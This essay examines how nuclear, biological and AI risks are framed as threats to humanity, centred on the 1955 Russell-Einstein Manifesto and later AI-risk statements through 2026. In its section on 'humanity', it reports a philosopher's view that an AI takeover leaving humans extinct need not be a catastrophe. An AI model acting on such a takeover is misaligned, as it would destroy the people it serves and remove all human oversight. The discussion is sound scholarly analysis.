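# Describing technological risk as a threat to humanity as a whole

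## What the claim of a threat to humanity says

Species framing means presenting a hazard as a threat to humanity as a whole rather than to particular people, groups or states. The best-known early case is the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955, in which a group of scientists warned about the hydrogen bomb. Scientists and company heads have since described engineered pathogens and advanced AI in the same way.

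"A nuclear war could end the human species" and "A nuclear war could kill you" are warnings about the same hazard, but either could be true without the other. In *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the field, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites modelling in which a war between Russia and the United States kills more than 5 billion people, most of them through famine, but he thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. If he is right, the warning about you holds for most people on Earth, and the warning about the species is probably wrong. A species could also end without a single violent death if its members stopped having children. The philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly considers this possibility, and thinks it unlikely, in *Existential Risks* (2002), the paper that made "existential risk" a technical term.

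A claim about the risk to humanity and a claim about the risk to an individual carry different information, even when both are true. BioEdge's *The end is nigh!*, a news item about a 2016 report from Oxford, gives a 0.1% chance per year that the human race dies out and, a line later, how likely an individual is to die in an extinction event. A reader who knows one of these risks still has to work out the other.

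### Exposure, loss and shared interest

A writer who calls something a threat to humanity usually asserts three things at once:

- Exposure: a single event or process could harm everyone.
- Loss: the end of the species would be worse than the sum of the deaths it involves.
- Shared interest: all people have the same reason to act against the hazard.

The exposure claim is that a hazard could reach all people together. Car crashes don't fit it, because no single crash can kill everyone. The claim's strength also depends on what "could" means. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time, because for him a risk exists wherever the best available knowledge leaves some probability of disaster. He also counts nuclear war, because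 nobody can be sure it would not destroy humanity. This standard is defensible for making decisions, but it is easy to meet. "Nobody has ruled it out" and "here is how it would happen" are both exposure claims, though the evidence for them differs greatly in strength.

The claim of exposure can be true even when the other claims are false. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to weaponise anthrax and carried out nerve agent attacks, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that it aimed to wipe out all of humanity except several thousand members. If a group like that obtained a pathogen that would in fact spare nobody, everyone would be in danger, but the group would not share the general interest in stopping it. The danger also would not settle what would be lost. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Someone who holds that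 view can regard eight billion deaths as a horror and still deny that the missing future generations add anything to it.

Arms races are a more common way for shared interest to fail than cults. Bostrom describes one in molecular nanotechnology (the hypothetical manufacture of machines at the scale of bacteria), where each rival would do better to build more weapons whatever the other did, even though both would be safer if neither built. He observes that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it. Countries also differ in what they would give up through restraint. A country with no arsenal, for example, gives up nothing when it calls for disarmament. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an argument from several scholars that countries worldwide bear the risks of nuclear arsenals and advanced AI, while a few nations of the Global North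 are mainly responsible for producing them.

Almost nobody wants humanity to go extinct, so people share an interest in avoiding extinction. But they may not all have reason to take the same step to avoid it, and describing a risk as a threat to humanity usually comes with a call for a particular step.

A species that stops reproducing is an example of loss on its own. If everyone chose this freely, no one would die early and no living person would have a complaint, so whatever was bad about it would lie in the lives and achievements that never came about. Bostrom concedes that the scenario would be no disaster if it really were better not to exist, and he says that his category of sudden extinction assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing.

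Finally, people can have a shared interest in preventing a threat that could neither harm everyone nor end the species. Suppose an asteroid is big enough to flatten only one region. Until astronomers have plotted its path, nobody knows which region it would hit, so self-preservation alone gives people everywhere much the same reason to pay for the telescopes.

### Extinction, catastrophe and existential risk

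Human extinction is the end of the species *Homo sapiens*. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the very wide range of environments in which people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Human efforts to understand the threat and respond to it would also have to fail. The event that makes extinction unavoidable could therefore happen well before the last person dies.

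A near-extinction catastrophe kills most people but leaves enough survivors for humanity to recover. Aum Shinrikyo's plan might have caused one had it worked, since a few thousand chosen people were meant to survive. Everyone outside the cult would have died, as in an extinction, but an ethicist who cares about future generations might think the chance of recovery matters more than almost anything else.

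Global catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm worldwide, whether or not humanity survives. Authors disagree about how large the harm must be. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which did much to establish the term, set no exact threshold. They consider 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage too little and 10 million deaths or $10 trillion enough, even if some region escapes unscathed. They deliberately leave the term vague between those figures. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, set the threshold at a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people today. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, a research agenda on extreme climate change, set it at a quarter and also required severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They call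 a 10% loss with the same disruption "decimation". They chose 10% to mark a loss with precedents and 25% to mark one without, and they admit that the numbers are partly arbitrary.

The choice of definition affects which past disasters count as threats to humanity. According to a HuffPost article on the 2016 report, the 1918 influenza killed up to one person in twenty worldwide, and the Black Death killed perhaps one in six.

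| Definition | Threshold | 1918 influenza | Black Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion clearly qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | 10% of world population | Falls short | Qualifies |
| Kemp and colleagues | 25% of world population, plus severe disruption of critical systems | Falls short | Falls short |

How common global catastrophes have been in history therefore depends on the definition. Some authors define the term without a death toll. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, mention studies that use the criterion of whether an event exceeds the resilience of global civilisation. The funder Open Philanthropy has used the term for risks that could change humanity's very long-term trajectory for the worse, from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living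 standards to extinction. People who disagree about whether AI or climate change is a "global catastrophic risk" may therefore mean different things by the term.

Existential risk is the most demanding and most contested of the four terms. Bostrom derived it from a grid that classifies risks by scope and intensity. The scope can be personal, local or global. The intensity is endurable if victims can recover or at least cope, and terminal if the harm destroys them or cripples them permanently. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and its bad outcome would, in Bostrom's words, "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

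Bostrom classes a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as terminal for the cities attacked but not existential, because humanity's potential would survive. In more recent modelling, which ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, such a war could kill over 2 billion people, about a quarter of everyone alive, although another team expects far less soot in the atmosphere and a milder outcome. A single war could therefore meet the strictest death toll in the table and still fall outside the definition of an existential risk.

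That gap exists because the definition measures something other than deaths. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves starts from the simple proposal that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species, and finds two problems with it. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, so the worry has to be about *premature* extinction. The proposal also leaves out disasters that people survive. One repair is to count any event that is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. Greaves acknowledges that this definition picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is very bad, which some philosophers dispute. The definition of existential catastrophe therefore already contains the loss claim, while "human extinction" is a biological term that does not.

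For this reason some researchers would drop the usual definition. Kemp and colleagues call it deeply ambiguous, because nobody can apply it without first specifying humanity's long-term values, and they prefer to study extinction and mass death directly. *Existential Change*, a chapter on climate risk, more plainly defines existential risk as a risk to the existence of some object, and asks authors to name that object, whether humanity or global industrial society. This would at least end some arguments between people who have different objects in mind. But it would also exclude a permanent dictatorship over a thriving population, which many people who use the term want to include.

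### "Humanity" and *Homo sapiens*

Bostrom's definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life. In later work he explained that by "humanity" he means this wider category rather than the biological species, because he sees no reason to think that species boundaries match what people have reason to value. The two meanings are easy to confuse. In *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, an article for general readers, Bostrom (2006) opens by asking when our own species will go extinct as the dinosaurs did, and a few lines later defines existential risk in terms of intelligent life.

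So the species could end while "humanity" continued. Suppose genetically enhanced descendants or artificial minds replaced *Homo sapiens*, and had the intelligence and capacity for feeling that made humans matter. Greaves holds that this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She adds in a footnote that even a takeover by AI without feelings, with humans extinct, need not be one if that AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. The definition does not depend on whether the replacement happens through a thousand generations of voluntary change or by killing everybody. In the second case, every person alive would have reason to object to the claim that it need not be a catastrophe.

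The opposite case is a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. People go on living and having children under it, so *Homo sapiens* is in no danger. But most future lives would go badly, and humanity would lose much of what it might have become. Greaves counts this as an existential catastrophe. She adds that observers shortly after the takeover could not be certain it was permanent, so on some definitions they could not be certain the catastrophe had happened.

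Anyone who takes "threat to humanity" to mean "we may all be killed" will therefore misread part of this literature. There are also other kinds of objections to the scheme. For example, *Endgame Philosophy* points out that it excludes genocide by definition.

### Frames, and what could test the claims

In communication research, a frame is a speaker's choice of which features of a subject to put forward and which to leave in the background. That choice suggests what kind of problem this is, who is responsible and what someone ought to do. Researchers distinguish equivalence frames, which give one fact in two wordings (90% of patients survive, 10% die), from emphasis frames, which highlight different facts or values. Describing a risk as a threat to the species is mostly emphasis framing. A message about the end of the species differs in content from one about a risk of personal death, so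 a listener who reacts more strongly to the first has not necessarily made a mistake. The listener may accept the claim about what would be lost.

Wording can also change experts' answers. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% probability to human extinction or an equally bad outcome from advanced AI, depending on how the surveyors framed the question. Because these figures include equally bad outcomes, they are not forecasts of extinction alone.

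Different kinds of evidence bear on each of the three claims. Exposure is a claim about the physical and social world, which researchers can test with models, historical data and, where these are insufficient, structured expert judgement. According to *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020), a model has to explain how a hazard starts to cause damage, how it grows to a global scale, and how it reaches everyone. Many scenarios describe the first step in detail but include little detail about the last. The quality of evidence also varies greatly. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that craters and sky surveys constrain estimates of asteroid risk fairly tightly, whereas no rigorous method exists for estimating the probability of a biological attack by terrorists in the next decade.

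No model can test the loss claim. Two people could agree on every death in a scenario, and on the date of the last one, and still disagree about whether the end of the species adds to the harm. Ethical arguments can change their minds, especially those about whether the absence of future people is bad and how to weigh suffering against happiness.

The evidence for a shared interest comes from political history, mainly from what states gave up after such warnings and whether their rivals gave up anything in return. Declarations are poor evidence because a government can sign a statement about a common danger and keep building the technology.

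## The 1955 manifesto and the nuclear texts around it

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its yield was fifteen megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. That was three times what the Americans had expected, according to McMaster University's *Man's Peril* (2019), a scholarly edition of a broadcast that the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave later in 1954. Fallout reached more than 200 Marshall Islanders and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the declared danger zone. One of the boat's 23 crew members later died.

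The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, used the contamination on the boat to deduce how the bomb worked. In April 1954 he had told British television viewers that a hydrogen bomb had two stages, a fission bomb and the fusion reaction it ignited, and that it released little more radioactivity than the Hiroshima bomb. Rotblat (1998), in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*, recalls that he then met a Japanese scientist whose measurements from the boat did not fit this account. He concluded that the bomb had a third stage, layers of uranium in which neutrons from the fusion reaction caused more fission. Its radioactivity therefore exceeded that of the Hiroshima bomb by nearly the same factor as its blast and heat did. He kept Russell informed of his findings.

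### "Man's Peril" and the search for signatories

Russell, then 82, was not an obvious author for a neutral appeal. In the late 1940s he had been willing, at least in private, to coerce the Soviet Union into accepting international control of atomic energy, as Bone recounts in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*. The first Soviet atomic bomb, in 1949, slowly changed his outlook, but he remained an opponent of Communism.

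Russell gave "Man's Peril" on BBC radio on 23 December 1954. The BBC had wanted to follow it with talks by a journalist and the runner Roger Bannister, so that listeners would hear from three generations. Russell refused to be part of a stunt. He wanted to make a solemn appeal to mankind to turn back from "universal suicide", and the BBC gave way. In the outline he dictated beforehand, the question was whether there should be any human beings, not who should dominate. Between six and seven million people heard the talk.

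Russell received many letters, and Butcher and Hill (2011), in a presentation on the founding of Pugwash, pick out two. They came from the German physicist Max Born and from Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and Communist who headed the World Federation of Scientific Workers. Born urged a statement by scientists, while Joliot-Curie was promoting a conference. Russell preferred a statement by a few eminent people. Bone thinks he expected Western scientists to stay away from a congress run by the federation, which had a reputation for following the Soviet line. Russell insisted that the signatories should have no common politics. Albert Einstein agreed, and suggested that someone like Joliot-Curie could sign if people from the other camp balanced him.

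Political balance among the signatories was hard to achieve. Russell sent Einstein a list of fifteen other proposed signatories in April 1955, but only five of them signed, according to McMaster University's notes on Einstein's reply. The American chemist Harold Urey disliked the inclusion of Communists from democratic countries. The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn objected that the eastern side had used peace resolutions as propaganda. Scientists in the Soviet Union and China also refused, History News Network reports, and the Indian physicist on the list did not sign.

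Besides Russell and Einstein, the final signatories were Born, Percy Bridgman, Leopold Infeld, Joliot-Curie, Hermann Muller, Linus Pauling, Cecil Powell, Rotblat and Hideki Yukawa. Infeld, a Pole, was the only one from a Communist country. Ten of the eleven lived in Europe or North America.

Einstein's signature was dated 11 April. He died a week later, while Russell was flying from Rome to Paris. Russell heard the news from the pilot and feared that the plan would collapse, but he found Einstein's letter waiting at his hotel. The signature helped make the Manifesto famous. It also meant that the text could not be changed, because nobody could ask Einstein to approve a revision.

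Russell presented the Manifesto at Caxton Hall in London on 9 July 1955. He first booked a small room, then a larger one, and finally the largest hall in the building, which the press filled. Rotblat chaired the meeting in case reporters asked technical questions about the bomb.

The signatories had called on scientists to meet and appraise the danger, and organising that meeting took two years. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, offered to host it in New Delhi, but Russell cancelled that plan after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising of 1956. The organisers returned to an earlier offer from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton to pay for a meeting in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he was born.

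Thinkers Lodge's *Statement of International Meeting* (1957) dates the conference to 7–10 July 1957. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries took part, and McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* lists seven Americans, three Soviet scientists and one Chinese scientist among them. The participants set up a committee to continue the work, and the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs grew out of it.

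Cold War politics affected the meeting from the opening session, where the Soviet delegation's interpreter added party propaganda to a speech he was translating, until a Russian-born American scientist corrected him. The organisers had to be careful even with the word "peace", because many people in the West took it for a Soviet slogan, as Kraft and Sachse (2020) explain in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. The organisers' claims of political neutrality did little to satisfy their Western critics.

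### The argument of the Manifesto

Russell drafted the Manifesto by marking up a typescript of "Man's Peril", so a reader can see what he changed, and some of the changes alter the argument.

| Point | "Man's Peril", December 1954 | Manifesto, July 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest bomb anyone could build | 25,000 times the Hiroshima bomb | 2,500 times the Hiroshima bomb |
| Would a war with H-bombs end the human race? | "quite likely" | "might quite possibly" |
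| What follows if people cannot forget their quarrels | universal death | the risk of universal death |
| Why the species is worth preserving | A long passage on human knowledge and art | "a remarkable history" |
| Who should move first | Neutral governments | Scientists, meeting in conference |

The signatories begin by saying that they speak as human beings, "members of the species Man", and not as members of a nation or creed. They ask readers to set aside their feelings about Communism and think of themselves only as members of a biological species. They say that nobody can want that species to disappear and that all people are equally in peril.

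Almost everyone would accept the statement about what people want. The statement about peril depends on the physical effects of a war. The word "equally" is probably too strong, since a Londoner in 1955 was surely in more danger than a sheep farmer in Patagonia, but the argument requires only that neither was safe.

If both sides are in danger, the signatories argue, readers should ask how to prevent a war that would be disastrous for all parties instead of how their own side could win.

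The signatories say the world might recover in a few centuries if everybody in London, New York and Moscow died, so they class the destruction of great cities among the "minor disasters" of a war with hydrogen bombs. Nobody would be left to recover if the human race ended. This is the loss claim, made nearly half a century before Bostrom separated endurable harms from terminal ones.

The Manifesto gives almost no argument for the claim, although Russell's broadcast had given one. Russell had told his listeners that humans had existed for only a moment of geological time, that the stars had shone for ages before anyone understood them, and that some people had shown a sublimity of feeling in art and religion that made the species worth preserving. He also mourned the animals, "whom no one can accuse of Communism or anti-Communism". He left all of this out of the Manifesto, though he may have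 done so only for length. The Manifesto offers little more than a promise of continual progress in happiness, knowledge and wisdom to explain why the death of everyone is so much worse than the death of nearly everyone.

The exposure claim rests on fallout. A large bomb exploded near the ground or under water throws radioactive particles into the upper air, and they come down as a deadly dust or rain. The signatories cite the Japanese fishermen as proof that this can happen far from the explosion. The fishermen's case shows that fallout can kill someone outside the expected zone, but not that it can kill everyone, and the signatories concede that nobody knows how far the particles might spread. Researchers later used models to study whether fallout, or the cold and darkness after a nuclear war, could kill everyone.

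Because of that gap, the signatories claim only that the worst is possible. Russell had made a stronger claim on the radio. A reviewer for The Spectator's *Television and Radio* (1954) took him to mean that radioactive pollution would probably extinguish all human, animal and vegetable life, and found this far more disturbing than *1984*. The Manifesto's wording is "might quite possibly" in Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), but only "might possibly" in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955). The practical argument in both versions is that experts consider the worst results possible and nobody can be sure they will not happen. Bostrom later applied the same undemanding standard to nuclear war. A government cannot use this standard alone to decide how much to give up for precaution.

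The signatories support the possibility with an appeal to authority. The best experts are unanimous, they write, their views do not depend on their politics, and those who know most are the gloomiest. The Manifesto names none of these experts. The broadcast quoted three of them, and their other opinions complicate the appeal:

- Sir John Slessor, a retired head of the Royal Air Force, called a world war "general suicide", yet had told television viewers that the bombs were a reason for real hope.
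- Sir Philip Joubert, a retired air chief marshal, warned of total destruction, but thought the hydrogen bomb might bring peace through deterrence.
- Lord Adrian, a physiologist and the president of the Royal Society, feared radioactivity that nobody could escape. Russell invited him to sign the Manifesto, and his refusal was Russell's most personal disappointment in the whole enterprise.

These men agreed about the danger but not about what to do. If they are a fair sample of the authorities Russell had in mind, expert opinion supported the claim that humanity was in danger much more than it supported his remedy.

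The signatories propose abolishing war. They argue that banning hydrogen bombs would not be enough, because both sides would start building them again as soon as war broke out, and a side that built them alone would inevitably win. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier statement that no steps can bring military victory any longer. Both statements can be true only if victory is impossible when both sides have the bomb but possible when only one does, which would give a state a strong reason to cheat on a ban.

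Russell had dealt with this problem of trust in the broadcast. He compared the two blocs to duellists who both feared death and wanted a settlement, but neither could propose one without looking like a coward, so their friends had to step in. He argued that neutral states should likewise appoint experts to report on the effects of a nuclear war, then ask all the great powers whether they accepted the findings. Neutral states had a selfish reason to do this, since a nuclear war would probably kill their people too. An earlier draft of the passage named India.

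The Manifesto omits the duellists and the commission of neutral experts, which Russell dropped after Joliot-Curie intervened. Its remaining proposal is a resolution urging governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war cannot serve their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. In *Standing against "Universal Death"* (National WWII Museum, 2023), Dawsey notes this drop in ambition and points out that ordinary people, whose lives are at stake, have hardly any role in the plan.

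### The three notes

Three notes follow the signatures, two by Joliot-Curie and one by Muller, an American geneticist. Joliot-Curie was still pressing for changes on the eve of the press conference. Russell writes in his *Autobiography* (1969) that Joliot-Curie's representative arrived at 11.30 that night and reached an agreement with him after midnight. The text had to stay as Einstein had signed it, so Joliot-Curie's objections went into footnotes. Russell had already used a footnote to satisfy an American signatory.

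In one note, Joliot-Curie adds "as a means of settling differences between States" to the main text's question of whether mankind shall renounce war. His wording leaves civil wars and revolutions outside the pledge, which would have mattered to a Communist, although he gives no reason in the note. The abolition of war would require limits on national sovereignty, and in his other note he wants all to agree to these limits, in the interests of all. Pro-Soviet groups at the time regarded supporters of world government, including Russell, as stooges of American imperialism.

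Muller's note concerns a paragraph in the main text that welcomes an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons as part of a general reduction of armaments. Russell disapproved of that policy and told Muller he had included the paragraph to conciliate Communist opinion. Muller signed on condition that "general reduction of armaments" meant "a concomitant balanced reduction of all armaments".

"Balanced" was a Western term in the disarmament talks. The Soviet Union wanted every major power to cut its conventional forces by about a third, which would have preserved its advantage in manpower. Western governments wanted cuts that would offset that advantage and were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons without such cuts.

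The signatories could agree, across the Cold War divide, that everyone was in danger and that human extinction would be a catastrophe. The three notes concern what states should do about the danger, where the same rule would have disadvantaged one side more than the other. None of them qualifies either point of agreement.

### "Vague and abstract"

Russell doubted that appeals to humanity work. In both the broadcast and the Manifesto, he suggests that people fail to grasp the situation chiefly because the word "mankind" feels "vague and abstract". He says they do not imagine the danger as one to themselves, their children and their grandchildren. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether the way a risk is described changes how people respond to it.

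McMaster University's textual notes show that the first typescript of the broadcast, from early December 1954, did not contain the passage. Russell added it on an extra sheet that he mentioned to the BBC on 16 December, when he needed to make the talk the right length. The sheet also held a blunter sentence, saying that people can scarcely grasp that they individually, and those they love, are in imminent danger of dying in agony. He left that sentence out on the air, but it appears in the Manifesto.

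The 1955 manifesto, the best-known early statement of the threat to humanity, is also a warning about personal danger. Its signatories begin by asking readers to think of themselves only as members of a species, then halfway through ask them to think of their own children. Each request makes the other more persuasive, but the danger to the species depended on fallout reaching every continent, while a London family in 1955 was in danger regardless.

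The wording in terms of individuals also limits how far into the future the concern extends. Russell mentions no one later than grandchildren. A parent who holds a person-affecting view could accept nearly the whole passage without thinking that the absence of future generations is a loss.

### Mainau, Anders, Jaspers and Schell

Six days after the press conference at Caxton Hall, a group of Nobel laureates issued a similar appeal from Mainau, an island in Lake Constance. Born and the German chemist Otto Hahn had organised it, initially with eighteen signatories, and had deliberately left out Communists. Born told Russell that they had done this on the advice of Infeld, the Polish signatory of the Manifesto, who thought an initiative from Western scholars alone would carry great weight. Hahn declined to sign Russell's text because so many of the others on the list were Communists or lived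 in the East. Russell welcomed the Mainau Declaration but regretted that no Communists had signed it, since he and Einstein had wanted to show that political opponents could agree.

The Mainau Declaration also said that science was giving mankind the means to destroy itself. But it went on to describe a smaller harm, warning that radioactivity could annihilate whole peoples, including neutral ones, and that nations that would not renounce force would cease to exist. A claim about whole peoples is easier to defend than one about the species, because it does not require fallout to reach everybody. It also concerns something governments already regard as their job, the survival of their own nations.

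The laureates also conceded that fear of the weapons might be keeping the peace for the moment, though they did not believe it could do so for long. The Manifesto contains no such concession. Russell made one a few months later in an unpublished typescript, where he wrote that the world owed the preservation of peace to nuclear weapons on both sides.

Günther Anders, a German philosopher living in Vienna, also wrote about the difficulty of imagining the danger, which Russell had attributed to the vagueness of the word "mankind". In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (*The Obsolescence of Man*, 1956) he argued that people can now produce far more than they can imagine or feel. They can kill hundreds of thousands with one bomb but cannot mourn or repent on that scale. If he was right, replacing "mankind" with "your children" would help only a little, because no wording would let people imagine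 the whole event. Anders wanted people to train their imaginations deliberately and to have the courage to be afraid.

Anders also changed the period over which the threat applies. The Manifesto presents extinction as the possible result of a war, so renouncing war would remove the danger. Anders replied in effect that nobody can unlearn how to make the bomb. Humanity could still destroy itself after disarming, and its task would be to put off the end for as long as possible. Dawsey credits him with the idea of "globocide". The word is modelled on "genocide" and so implies that somebody does the killing, whereas "universal death" could describe an accident or a plague.

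The philosopher Karl Jaspers agreed that the bomb threatened everyone but disputed the conclusions drawn from this. *Die Atombombe und die Zukunft des Menschen* (1958), published in English as *The Future of Mankind*, considers the bomb, which could end human life, alongside totalitarian rule, which could end the freedom that he believed made life worth living. Jaspers did not think survival automatically outweighed freedom, and he thought that in an extreme case people might be justified in risking the bomb's use to resist totalitarian rule.

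He argues that people exposed to the same danger need not share an interest in one policy, since someone who dreads extinction may still accept some risk of it to avoid permanent tyranny. Russell partly shared this view. He said in the broadcast that he did not want the West to avert war by "abject submission", a phrase that does not appear in the Manifesto.

Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) brought the argument about danger to the species to a large new audience. It first appeared in the *New Yorker* during a new phase of the arms race. Schell, an American journalist, listed more physical effects than Russell and gave particular weight to damage to the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. He admitted that scientists could not predict extinction with confidence, because they understood too little about how the Earth's living systems would respond, but he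 argued that this ignorance was itself a reason to act. In his view, nobody may gamble with the species, and people should treat the possibility of extinction, morally, as if it were a certainty. He also defended the loss claim more fully than the Manifesto does, with an argument about the unborn.

Schell's rule is stronger than anything in the Manifesto, whose signatories claim only that the worst is possible and that this should change policy. He reasoned that the stake is infinite in human terms, so even a small chance of losing it also counts as infinite. But the rule cannot rank policies that each carry some chance of extinction. A defender of deterrence could reply that disarming might make war more likely, and claim the same infinite weight for keeping the weapons. To choose, a government would need to estimate how much each policy raises or lowers the risk, and Schell did not think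 anyone could do that.

He thought the danger would last as long as sovereign states kept the right to go to war, so he called for a different political order. He left others to work out what that order should be.

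## Statements on AI, engineered organisms and other new technologies

Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Two years later the magazine put the Doomsday Clock on its cover, set to seven minutes to midnight. Midnight meant nuclear war. In 2007 the *Bulletin* moved the clock to five minutes to midnight, citing climate change as a reason for the first time. It has since added biological threats and "disruptive technologies", which include AI. The clock stood at 85 seconds to midnight in July 2026, when *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) covered a meeting in Rome on AI and nuclear weapons for the *Bulletin*.

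The clock is harder to interpret now that it covers more threats. When it moved to two minutes to midnight in 1953, readers knew that hydrogen bombs were the reason, but a reader in 2026 can't tell from the clock alone whether it moved because of nuclear weapons, climate change or AI. The seconds don't represent a probability, and midnight no longer means a single event. A nuclear war and a much hotter climate would harm different people over different periods, and neither would necessarily cause human extinction.

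### From one sentence to a call for a slowdown

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories hold that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explain that people had found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text would let them do so and let everyone see how many others agreed.

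Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, signed the 2023 statement. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run three of the leading AI companies. Scientists in the Soviet Union and China had refused to sign Bertrand Russell's 1955 Manifesto, but the 2023 signatories include researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the head of research at the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence. The statement's brevity probably helped it attract these signatures. It is a single sentence with no specific request to any state, while the notes to the 1955 Manifesto concern what states should do.

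The statement is about how much priority to give the risk of extinction from AI, and it doesn't estimate how likely extinction is. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War". Two risks can deserve equal priority when one is much less likely but would do more damage, so a signatory could accept the statement while rejecting the headline.

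In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024) asked scientists not to create bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. Some of the 38 authors worked in the field they wanted to restrict, including Kate Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror cell.

The next major AI statement asked for much more than the first. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that on 22 October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute,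 a think tank that works on large-scale technological risks, organised the appeal and later counted 134,015 signatures. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

Neither condition has a threshold, so signatories could disagree about whether it had been met. Although the text uses the word "prohibition", Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

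The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) contains 33 principles, while the 2025 statement makes one demand. According to the declaration, signatories agree with "the spirit" of these principles, which range from off-switches for powerful systems to criminal penalties for some executives. The AFL-CIO, the federation of American trade unions, supported the declaration through its technology institute. Like Joliot-Curie and Muller in 1955, it accepted the common cause but added a note about what to do, in this case a supplement on collective bargaining and displaced workers.

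The Rome Declaration of 16 July 2026 has the closest link to the 1955 Manifesto. Pugwash, the organisation that grew out of the Manifesto, helped to organise the meeting that produced the declaration, which was held on the grounds of the Pope's summer residence. More than 200 people took part, and Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) lists AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them. The text, in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), ends with the Manifesto's appeal to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". It calls for nuclear disarmament, a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI (the most capable systems at any time) and a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command.

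Less than two weeks later, on 28 July, employees of the AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes the first signatories as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324 signatories. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request but pointed out that it would prepare for future coordination without changing the current pace of development.

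Two further appeals followed in September. In a letter of 4 September, state lawmakers behind three American AI safety laws asked the companies to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

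| Text | Who is in danger | Mechanism | Likelihood | Request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Everyone, by implication | None | No estimate | Treat extinction from AI as a global priority | AI scientists and heads of AI companies |
| Mirror-life warning, December 2024 | People, animals and plants | Infections that immune systems fail to stop | The authors cannot rule it out | Do not create mirror bacteria | 38 scientists |
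| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody named | None | No estimate | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | More than 134,000 people |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Humanity, with families, children and workers singled out | Companies replace people and concentrate power | No estimate | 33 principles, including a ban on superintelligence for now | 908 people and 313 organisations |
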